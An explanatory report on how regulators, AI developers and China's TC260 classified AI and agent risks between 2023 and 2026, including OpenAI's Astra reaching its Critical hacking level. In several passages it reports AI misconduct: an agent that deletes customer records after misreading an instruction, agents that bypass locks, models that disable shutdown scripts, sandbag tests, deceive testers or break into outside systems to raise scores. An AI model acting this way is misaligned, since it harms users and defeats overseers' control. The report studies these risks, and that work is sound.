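In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, introduced the "SI control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the policies or security measures that limit its task or keep people in charge. Actions that an attacker instructed do not count. The definition is for companies that train and test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices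 may also suit companies that deploy them.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft on deliberate attacks, followed a month later. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents and has added a separate index of attacks on them. Comments are open until December 18, 2026. The draft covers agent failures caused by attackers, while the earlier document covers those caused by uninstructed actions.

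The OCC addressed ordinary business use in its framework for examiners, issued on November 4, almost seven months after the model guidance that left out generative and agentic AI. Under the framework, a bank may assign each use of AI to a risk tier based on its possible consequences, the "transfer of agency" to the system, and the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists more detailed factors, including whether an action is reversible, the system's permissions, and which other systems depend on it. The law firm adds that the framework is not enforceable, and the OCC calls its tiers illustrative and expects to revise the framework regularly.

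Technical sophistication matters less than what a system can do. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's April 2026 guidance excluded software that only follows fixed rules, so it might not cover such an agent, even though the OCC's other 2026 document could place the agent in a high tier.

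### The dispute over a separate category

All these lists involve a dispute over whether new kinds of AI need their own risk category. The OCC told examiners not to treat SI as a separate category, because it adds to or changes risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. The European Commission reasons similarly when it says that the AI Act's existing definitions cover agents.

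A practical argument for this view is that banks already have people, budgets and reporting lines for operational risk. A separate agent category could duplicate the work of operational risk staff, or give them a reason to leave a faulty payment to the AI team. The category would also need a clear boundary, but Osmond and Jego found that official documents still define "agentic" inconsistently. Examiners might then argue about whether a scheduled program that uses a language model is an agent, instead of assessing what damage it could do.

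Supporters of a separate category reply that some failures belong to no single component. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) make this case in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, written for the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera. They distinguish residual risks, which remain after developers have tested a model by itself, from emergent risks, which appear when the model, its tools, its memory and other agents work together. They argue that the usual scores for software flaws are insufficient here because each score rates a weakness in one component and leaves out the harm it can lead to elsewhere.

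Ghosh and colleagues also point out that engineers usually define security in terms of attackers. In one of their examples, a user says "Plan my day efficiently" and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment. This harms the user, but a security team looking for an attacker would not find one.

An opinion article in American Banker also argues that errors can spread through networks of agents, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input. It cites a finding by Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. Galileo sells AI monitoring tools, and the figure depends heavily on how the agents are connected, so it is better evidence that errors can spread than of how far they usually spread.

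Some tests also suggest that the system around a model matters. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) attacked two AI systems, a single-agent restaurant receptionist and a multi-agent stock adviser, running each with the same four models. They used 120 scenarios in each of seven risk domains and concluded that a system's design affected its weaknesses more than the choice of model did. But the two systems did different jobs, so the tests can't separate the effect of the design from that of the task. The researchers also replaced any scenario that was too weak to challenge a baseline agent, so the reported rates, such as an average of 56% for "governance" risk, are not everyday failure rates.

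The seven domains give some support to the opposing view. Kumar and colleagues designed them for agents and drew on OWASP's work, but privacy, output quality, reliability and access control are also familiar concerns for systems that are not agents.

Companies have not settled whether to treat AI as its own category of risk. Raman Jones (2026), in *AI won't stay in its risk category*, reported that JP Morgan had listed AI as a standalone risk factor in its annual filing for the first time. This disclosure to investors covers AI in general, but the bank could still manage a faulty agent as an operational risk.

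### One deletion under eight schemes

Suppose the manager of an online shop tells an agent to "clear out the old test accounts", meaning accounts that programmers once made for testing. The agent interprets this as both old accounts and test accounts, and deletes the records of 3,000 customers. Nobody attacked the agent, and its login allowed deletions.

| Scheme | Where the deletion belongs |
|---|---|
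| NIST's Generative AI Profile | No clear place; perhaps "Human-AI configuration", if the manager relied on the agent too much |
| OWASP, language-model list of 2025 | Excessive agency |
| OWASP, agentic list | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| Microsoft | Misinterpretation of instructions, an existing failure |
| Singapore | Erroneous action |
| OCC, if the shop were a bank | Operational risk, with a tier that depends on the consequences and on how much the agent could do alone |
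| NIST's draft on attacks | Outside its scope |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's control incident | Debatable |

How to classify the last case depends on what "uninstructed" means. The manager asked for deletions, but not these ones, and the definition includes implicit limits on the task. Investigators could disagree about whether the deletion was a misunderstanding or a breach of an obvious limit.

Existing categories explain this accident well. The login had too much access (a security failure), the agent misread a sentence (a reliability failure), and nobody had to approve a mass deletion (an accountability failure). Human administrators have also deleted the wrong records with a careless command, and describing those accidents did not require a new kind of risk. The shop could have prevented the loss by withholding permission to delete or requiring a confirmation, and could have repaired the damage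 from a backup. The agent-specific lists recommend much the same measures.

With this approach, each team could miss its share of the problem. The security team may close the case because there was no attacker. The people who tested the model may have seen it misread similar sentences, but in a chat window the misreading produced only a wrong answer. If the shop records three minor failures in three registers, its directors may not notice that agents are causing a growing share of its losses. Noting on each record that an agent acted without approval would fix this without a separate category.

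A slightly different accident is harder to classify under the old categories. After one agent mistakenly deletes 3,000 accounts, a billing agent notices that they are gone and cancels their subscriptions, and an email agent then tells the customers that they have left. The billing and email agents have only the permissions they need, and both respond correctly to the information they receive. Investigators can trace the first mistake to the deletion. OWASP's "cascading failures" category explains why the mistake spread so far, which "reliability" does not, and it directs attention to the connections between the agents.

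The control incident category is also useful if the manager has locked the customer database and the agent bypasses the lock to finish its task. "Unauthorised access" is an accurate label for this, but it normally leads people to look for an intruder or a dishonest employee. The shop would have neither, and would need to find out why its own agent didn't stop at the lock.

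## AI developers' danger thresholds and their revisions, 2023 to 2026

Under their own policies, the companies that train the most advanced models classify each model by the worst things it could help somebody do or could do by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies began as voluntary promises, and each company has since changed its categories.

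### How a threshold works

A developer sets up a capability threshold in four steps. The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies them to biological and chemical weapons like this:

1. *Name a danger.* Terrorists might use a model to make a known weapon.
2. *Define a level.* A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021.
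3. *Test for it.* OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached the level. It may then order slower studies, such as laboratory trials.
4. *Attach safeguards.* OpenAI must protect a High model against theft during development and against misuse before release.

The reference year in the second step keeps the baseline from rising with each release. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the tools people already had, many small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any one of them crossing the threshold.

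Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold is the hardest step. A model that fails an easy biology test is probably below the threshold, but one that passes may still be no help to a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

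A capability threshold also leaves out how likely anyone is to cause harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A capability threshold indicates only how severe the harm could be.

### OpenAI's first two editions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

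OpenAI's autonomy scale described AI agents before they were in common use. A "low" model could take single steps when told to. A "medium" model could complete a chain of actions, such as renting a server. A "critical" model could survive and copy itself with little human help, escape from the company's computers, or do AI research entirely by itself.

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the four categories to three "tracked" ones: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). To be tracked, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counted as "severe" if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

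OpenAI put five other abilities into "research categories", which it would study without setting High and Critical levels for them:

- carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- deliberately doing badly on safety tests
- undermining its own safeguards
- helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons

The first two came from the old autonomy category. OpenAI said it had not worked out how they could cause severe harm in enough detail to track them. It moved nuclear weapons risk because nobody can study it fully without classified information. OpenAI put persuasion in neither group.

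OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions, and allowed the release of High models with adequate safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) contrasted this with the earlier promise to release nothing above medium. The change was smaller than that comparison suggests, because the 2023 limit applied to the score after safeguards, so either edition would have allowed the release of a dangerous model with good enough protections.

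A new clause about competitors more clearly loosened OpenAI's rules. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI moved several of the lines as well:

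| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Attacks unknown flaws of every severity in all software | Does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
| Weapons, High | Helps a novice make a known weapon, or an expert develop a new one | Only the novice's case remains | Harder to reach |
| Weapons, Critical | One of three routes: helps anyone at all make a known weapon | That route removed | Harder to reach |
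| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully by itself, for example by doubling computing efficiency | Outperforms human researchers, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Probably harder to reach |

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the new edition better organised but "totally inadequate" on misalignment, where models pursue aims their makers did not intend.

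### Astra reaches the top level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In a test not long before, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Eleven days later, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI used milder wording in its own *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the environments in which models operate.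 It also stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new edition of its Preparedness Framework by early December, so the April 2025 edition still seems to be in force. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an article on its safeguards at each stage of a model's life, but did not present it as a new edition of the framework.

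OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led studies, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

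The threshold requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and the published examples mostly involve browsers and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough. Under the 2023 wording, it could have argued that no model can attack *all* software. However, both editions also rate a model Critical if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28 and stopped Astra work that did not meet new security rules, but smaller-scale training continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in any part of development over safety.

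Whether this amounts to a halt is debatable. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, but by then it had put in place new safeguards, which it described in blog posts. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was safe enough to release, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. One reason was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby computers instead of doing the very difficult task they were given. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

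OpenAI released its first model with High hacking ability in February 2026, and about seven months later Astra reached Critical, the framework's highest level. A later model that is far better at hacking than Astra would get the same label, which is a good reason to revise the scale.

### Anthropic's nine editions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe or that showed early signs of autonomy. The company left level 4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need.

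The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the revisions:

| Edition | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Levels now describe safeguards only; AI research threshold added; self-copying no longer triggers level 3 |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
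| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More outside oversight; no change to thresholds |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again |

The October 2024 edition classified models and safeguards separately. Under the first edition, a "level 3 model" needed level 3 protection in general, but under the new one, a model that was dangerous in one respect needed only the safeguards for that danger. This is more precise, since a model may be good at biology and poor at AI research.

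The February 2026 rewrite changed what the thresholds oblige Anthropic to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had restated the original commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The rewritten policy lists two sets of measures for each threshold. Anthropic plans to adopt the first set whatever its competitors do. It thinks the whole industry should adopt the second set, which is usually stricter, but does not promise to do so alone.

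Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a line, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND study that found that protection against the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible". It said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

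In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish its safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. GovAI, a research institute, welcomed these additions in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still relied mostly on the company's own account. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep, but feared other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

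### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been especially difficult to define. By July 2026, there were two ways to meet it. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. The second way requires two things:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI.
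- It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and that further acceleration will follow.

"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computation as the year before and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to using 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computation. A year at twice the rate is then equivalent to using 9 × 9 = 81 times as much, not 18.

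The July revision addressed a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual rate. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, even though progress would be twice as fast as without the tools. It reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate might simply continue.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Considering future models lets a company act before the danger arrives, which helps when progress is fast. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast that relies on a company's unpublished research.

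Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop development. Its plans at this level include ambitious security research, detailed monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI, which was slowing down, with Anthropic, which said that no pause would be necessary if it followed its planned safeguards.

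### Persuasion removed, manipulation added

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025, the company widened biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also replaced the autonomy category with an exploratory one for "deceptive alignment", in which a model deliberately undermines human control.

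Google DeepMind added a level for "harmful manipulation" in the third edition, which came out in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The company also extended its work on misalignment, particularly for models that could accelerate AI research and might resist attempts to direct them or shut them down.

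OpenAI's former persuasion category had four levels. A low-level model was about as convincing as a poor-quality article, and a medium-level model matched a typical newspaper opinion piece. A high-level model could influence a whole country, and a critical-level model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

The company said it removed the persuasion category because many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content, and because persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm. It would rely instead on a ban on using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse after release. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found this reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is not always harmful. In one study, conversations with chatbots led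 people to question conspiracy theories.

Critics thought OpenAI had applied its reasons too broadly. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children or for people under authoritarian governments. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, objects more specifically that society may be able to cope with ordinary propaganda but could hardly cope with a model that can talk almost anyone into anything. OpenAI had defined the critical level of persuasion risk as that ability, and a company needs to watch for it before it appears.

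Google DeepMind said its new level applied its research on how generative AI manipulates people. The EU's Code of Practice, which had named harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks two months earlier, may also have influenced the decision. Google's definition covers only manipulation likely to cause severe harm, which partly addresses the objection that persuasion can be harmless. Such manipulation is still difficult to measure, because a laboratory test can show that people changed their minds but not that an election would have gone differently.

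In May 2026, OpenAI restored the category in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to show how it complies with the EU Code and a Californian law. The document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but has no levels for it, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The harm needed to qualify as a systemic risk is also much smaller, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out manipulation, remains the foundation of its approach.

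### How autonomy lost its place

All three companies included autonomy as a category in their first editions but had downgraded or replaced it by April 2025, just as agents were coming into wide use. The table compares their categories.

| Edition | Weapons | Hacking | AI research | Autonomy or loss of control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | No separate threshold | No | Yes | No |
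| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Part of autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes | Checkpoint only | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deceptive alignment, exploratory | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Research only | Removed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment, exploratory | Manipulation |
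| OpenAI's legal document, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control | Yes, mostly exploratory | Manipulation, no levels |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Biological and chemical | No separate threshold | Yes | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | No |

Anthropic explained that it had included self-copying in 2023 to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger. A year later, it decided that a model with the modest abilities it had described did not need level 3 safeguards. It therefore turned the threshold into a checkpoint, at which it would run more tests and prepare safeguards faster.

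Removing or downgrading the old categories made some sense, because renting a server or finishing a long task is not dangerous in itself, and by 2026 ordinary agents routinely did such things. How much harm an agent can do depends on its aims and on what it can access. But the companies did so before they had firm replacements, and the most directly relevant categories at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still exploratory when agents became widespread.

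Anthropic's 2026 threshold is better suited to agents. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Anthropic calls the entries on its list "capability or usage" thresholds, and this one depends on both. The same model could therefore be below the threshold in a customer's chat window and above it inside an AI company, where it might tamper with its successor's training. Singapore's framework for agents and the OCC's tiers for banks also take account of a system's access.

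Anthropic has no comparable threshold for hacking. The ability that made Astra Critical under OpenAI's thresholds would not, by itself, cross any threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 edition. Differences in how many thresholds the two companies' models have crossed therefore reflect differences between the lists as much as differences between the models.

### Learning from evidence, or moving the line

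Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn in 2025 that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their systems came close to posing them. The companies say they are learning as they go. The timing of some revisions supports Bogen's concern.

In May 2025, the month it first used its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its level 3 security standard stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers covered by level 3 were more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's protections than from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but Anthropic had nearly two years to reach this conclusion before the standard applied.

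On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to automate entry-level research work. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained this requirement. However, it had already promised to report on that risk for its most capable models without waiting for the threshold, and it published one such report on the same day.

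Persuasion at OpenAI is a weaker example. The company had rated its o1 model medium for persuasion in 2024, so a model one level higher would have exceeded the old limit for release. But there is no public evidence that a model was about to reach that level.

Companies that only wanted to avoid their own rules would probably have handled two other changes differently. OpenAI made its Critical threshold for hacking easier to reach, then applied it to Astra, its most valuable new model. That delayed Astra, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. Anthropic narrowed its AI research threshold in July 2026 but still declared four months later that it had met the narrower threshold.

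The promises attached to the thresholds have weakened more consistently than the thresholds themselves. OpenAI allowed itself to respond to less careful competitors, and Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what others did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who helped develop the original idea, explains that one goal of such policies was to force developers to work urgently on safeguards by barring them from training a more capable model until the safeguards were ready. That pressure is weaker if the company can change the policy when the safeguards are late.

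Both companies list their changes and give reasons, so outsiders can at least compare a new definition with the old one. OpenAI's next edition will be harder to judge, because the company is writing it while it already has a model at the top level. It has good reason to add a level above Critical. If it also raises the threshold for Critical in hacking, Astra's successors could face fewer restrictions than Astra did, even if they are better at hacking.

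## China's national framework in three yearly editions, 2024 to 2026

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) has published a new edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024. The editions give a more regular record of changes in risk classification than AI developers' thresholds, which developers revise at irregular intervals, sometimes while a model awaits release. TC260 writes many of China's technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator.

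*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as non-binding guidance. But in an interview excerpted in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (Li, 2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the 2026 edition a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising companies.

The drafters have varied between editions. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the work on the second, with contributors including Alibaba and Huawei. For the third, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice, names a state institute for cyberspace studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration.

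| Edition | Release date | Top-level classes | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 9, 2024 | Inherent and application risks | – |
| 2.0 | September 15, 2025 | Inherent, application and derivative risks | Grading of risks; a principle on preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 | September 14, 2026 | The same three | Separate headings for agents, embodied AI and cybersecurity; an appendix on agents |

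### A new class with some old contents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides 26 risks equally into inherent risks and application risks. Inherent risks come from the technology's models and algorithms, its data, and the systems it runs on. Application risks come from using the technology, and TC260 grouped them by where the harm falls: cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking, and ethics.

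The 2025 edition added derivative risks, which are the effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards expert based in China, these include job losses, pressure on energy supplies, and threats to education and innovation.

Some of the derivative risks had appeared in the 2024 edition's ethics group, which included a warning that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes a derivative risk from the 2025 edition that AI is "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education". The two passages read like different translations of nearly the same Chinese text. The risk of AI seizing control from humans, listed last in the ethics group in 2024, also moved to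 the derivative class. The warnings about land, water and electricity had no counterpart in the 2024 list.

The old and new editions are easy to confuse. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 edition as already having all three classes, though that edition has only two. The English translation of the 2026 edition also calls the third class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, though the Chinese word is the same in both.

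Sheehan and Singer say the 2025 edition's entry on weapons may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training includes knowledge with military uses. The 2024 edition had a shorter entry on the same danger. One remedy hardly changed between the two editions, which both instruct developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training.

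### Where the 2024 entries went

TC260's edits to its list are clearest in the inherent risks. The table shows what became of the 13 entries from 2024 in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Some of the changes may date from the 2025 edition.

| Entry in 2024 | Place in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Algorithms | Nearly word for word |
| Bias and discrimination | Algorithms | Small additions |
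| Robustness | Algorithms | Nearly word for word |
| Unreliable output | Models, as "hallucination" | Renamed and moved |
| Adversarial attack | Models, as "injection attacks" | Now includes malicious instructions in a prompt |
| Stealing and tampering | No entry of its own | Split between injection attacks and computing facilities |
| Improper content and poisoning | Data | Split into two entries |
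| Illegal collection of data | Data | Merged with data leakage |
| Data leakage | Data | Merged with illegal collection |
| Poor annotation | Data | Nearly word for word |
| Defects and backdoors | Computing facilities and operating environment | Extended to the skills and plug-ins that agents use |
| Computing infrastructure | Computing facilities and operating environment | Extended to faulty chips, stolen models and hijacked training |
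| Supply chain | Computing facilities and operating environment | Nearly word for word, with "services" added |

Computing facilities now have their own heading, but two of the three entries under it, on computing infrastructure and supply chains, already appeared in 2024. The supply-chain entry still concerns "certain countries" that use export restrictions to cut off chips and software. It reflects China's position in a trade dispute, so TC260 has little reason to rewrite it when AI technology changes.

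The entries that stayed almost the same describe properties of neural networks, or of the people who label data for them, that apply to agents as they did to the image classifiers of the 2010s. Entries about how attackers reach a model and what software surrounds it changed the most.

Five of the 2026 inherent risks had no entry of their own in 2024: unreliable safety mechanisms, unexpected behaviour, training data of unknown origin, false statements about individuals, and defects in synthetic data. The entry on safety mechanisms distinguishes closed models, whose protections outsiders can hardly audit, from open-source models, whose protections anyone can remove and whose developers can't repair every copy. Intellectual property is no longer named among the inherent risks. The 2024 edition mentioned it in connection with stolen algorithms and training data, while the nearest 2026 entry covers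 only whether the data came from a lawful source.

### The parts of an agent

The application class of 2026 opens with agents. TC260 divides their risks into four, which correspond to four parts of an agent:

- *Identity and permissions*: someone steals or imitates the agent's credentials, or its owner gives it too much access. It then uses tools or opens files that it shouldn't.
- *Reasoning and planning*: the agent misunderstands what the user wants, strays from the task, or follows a goal that an attacker has planted. The cause may also be a design limit or a change in its surroundings.
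- *Tool calls*: an attacker takes over a tool or contaminates its replies, or the agent overloads a resource.
- *Memory*: the agent keeps information it should have discarded, remembers it wrongly, or stores something an attacker has planted. An attacker may also steal what it has stored.

This arrangement makes it easy for an engineer to check the login, the planner, the tools and the memory in turn. It fits the online shop's accident reasonably well. The agent that deleted 3,000 customers' records had misread an instruction, which is a planning risk, and its login allowed more than the job needed, which is a permissions risk.

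The later part of the accident, in which a billing agent and an email agent respond correctly to the missing records, fits none of the four, because every part of each agent worked as intended. TC260 does list cascading failures, but under embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot or self-driving vehicle), and its example is a group of machines in a warehouse or on a production line. Cascading failures can also happen among agents that only exchange messages.

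Embodied AI has four risks too: sensors that mislead the machine, actions that injure people, harmful relationships with users, and failures that spread through a group. The 2024 edition mentioned self-driving cars only as an example of AI in everyday life, alongside medical diagnosis.

Cybersecurity has grown from one entry about criminals using AI into a heading of its own. One entry covers the spread of attack skills to people who can describe an attack in ordinary language, and another covers fixed-rule defences that can't keep up. A third describes an agent that breaks the rules to complete a legitimate task and attacks a computer system without being asked.

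TC260's headings now use more than one unit of classification. Agents and embodied AI are kinds of system, while cybersecurity is something that can suffer harm. An agent's unprompted attack could go under agents or cybersecurity. It could also go in a different class, the inherent risks of models, where TC260 lists similar behaviour.

### When a model departs from expectations

That entry covers models that break rules to reach a goal. Such a model might acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around its protections, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse in tests, or broke into a real outside system to improve a score. The last example resembles the Hugging Face breach, although TC260 names no company.

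The idea of AI acquiring outside resources by itself appears in all three editions, but in different places:

| Edition | Class | How TC260 describes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Application, under ethics | A danger "in the future", together with self-awareness and seizing control |
| 2025 | Derivative | A possible result of a sudden leap in intelligence |
| 2026 | Inherent, under models | Something models may do to complete a task, with reported cases |

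The 2026 entry doesn't mention self-awareness, which is a clear improvement because engineers can test whether a model disables a shutdown script but have no accepted test for whether it is aware of itself. The entry also assigns the problem to the people who build models. The 2024 edition listed it in the ethics group, next to changing attitudes to childbirth, where a development team might never have looked.

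The introduction to the 2026 classification still lists the larger fear, AI escaping human control, among the derivative risks. TC260's two classes roughly resemble the "observed" and "anticipated" labels of DeepMind's researchers, although a reader has to notice that the two entries are about related dangers.

### Three factors and five levels

The 2024 edition contained only the idea of grading AI systems. In 2025, TC260 introduced risk grades based on the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

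Suppose a company sells the same model to three customers. A canteen uses it to plan menus, a village clinic uses it to sort patients by urgency, and a national hospital chain does the same as the clinic. The model is equally intelligent in all three cases, but the clinic's risk is higher than the canteen's because of the setting, and the hospital chain's is higher still because one fault could affect patients across the country.

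The EU's AI Act also considers all three factors, but in separate parts of the law, while TC260 combines them into one grade. The hard part is deciding how to weigh them. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 asked each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on the subject.

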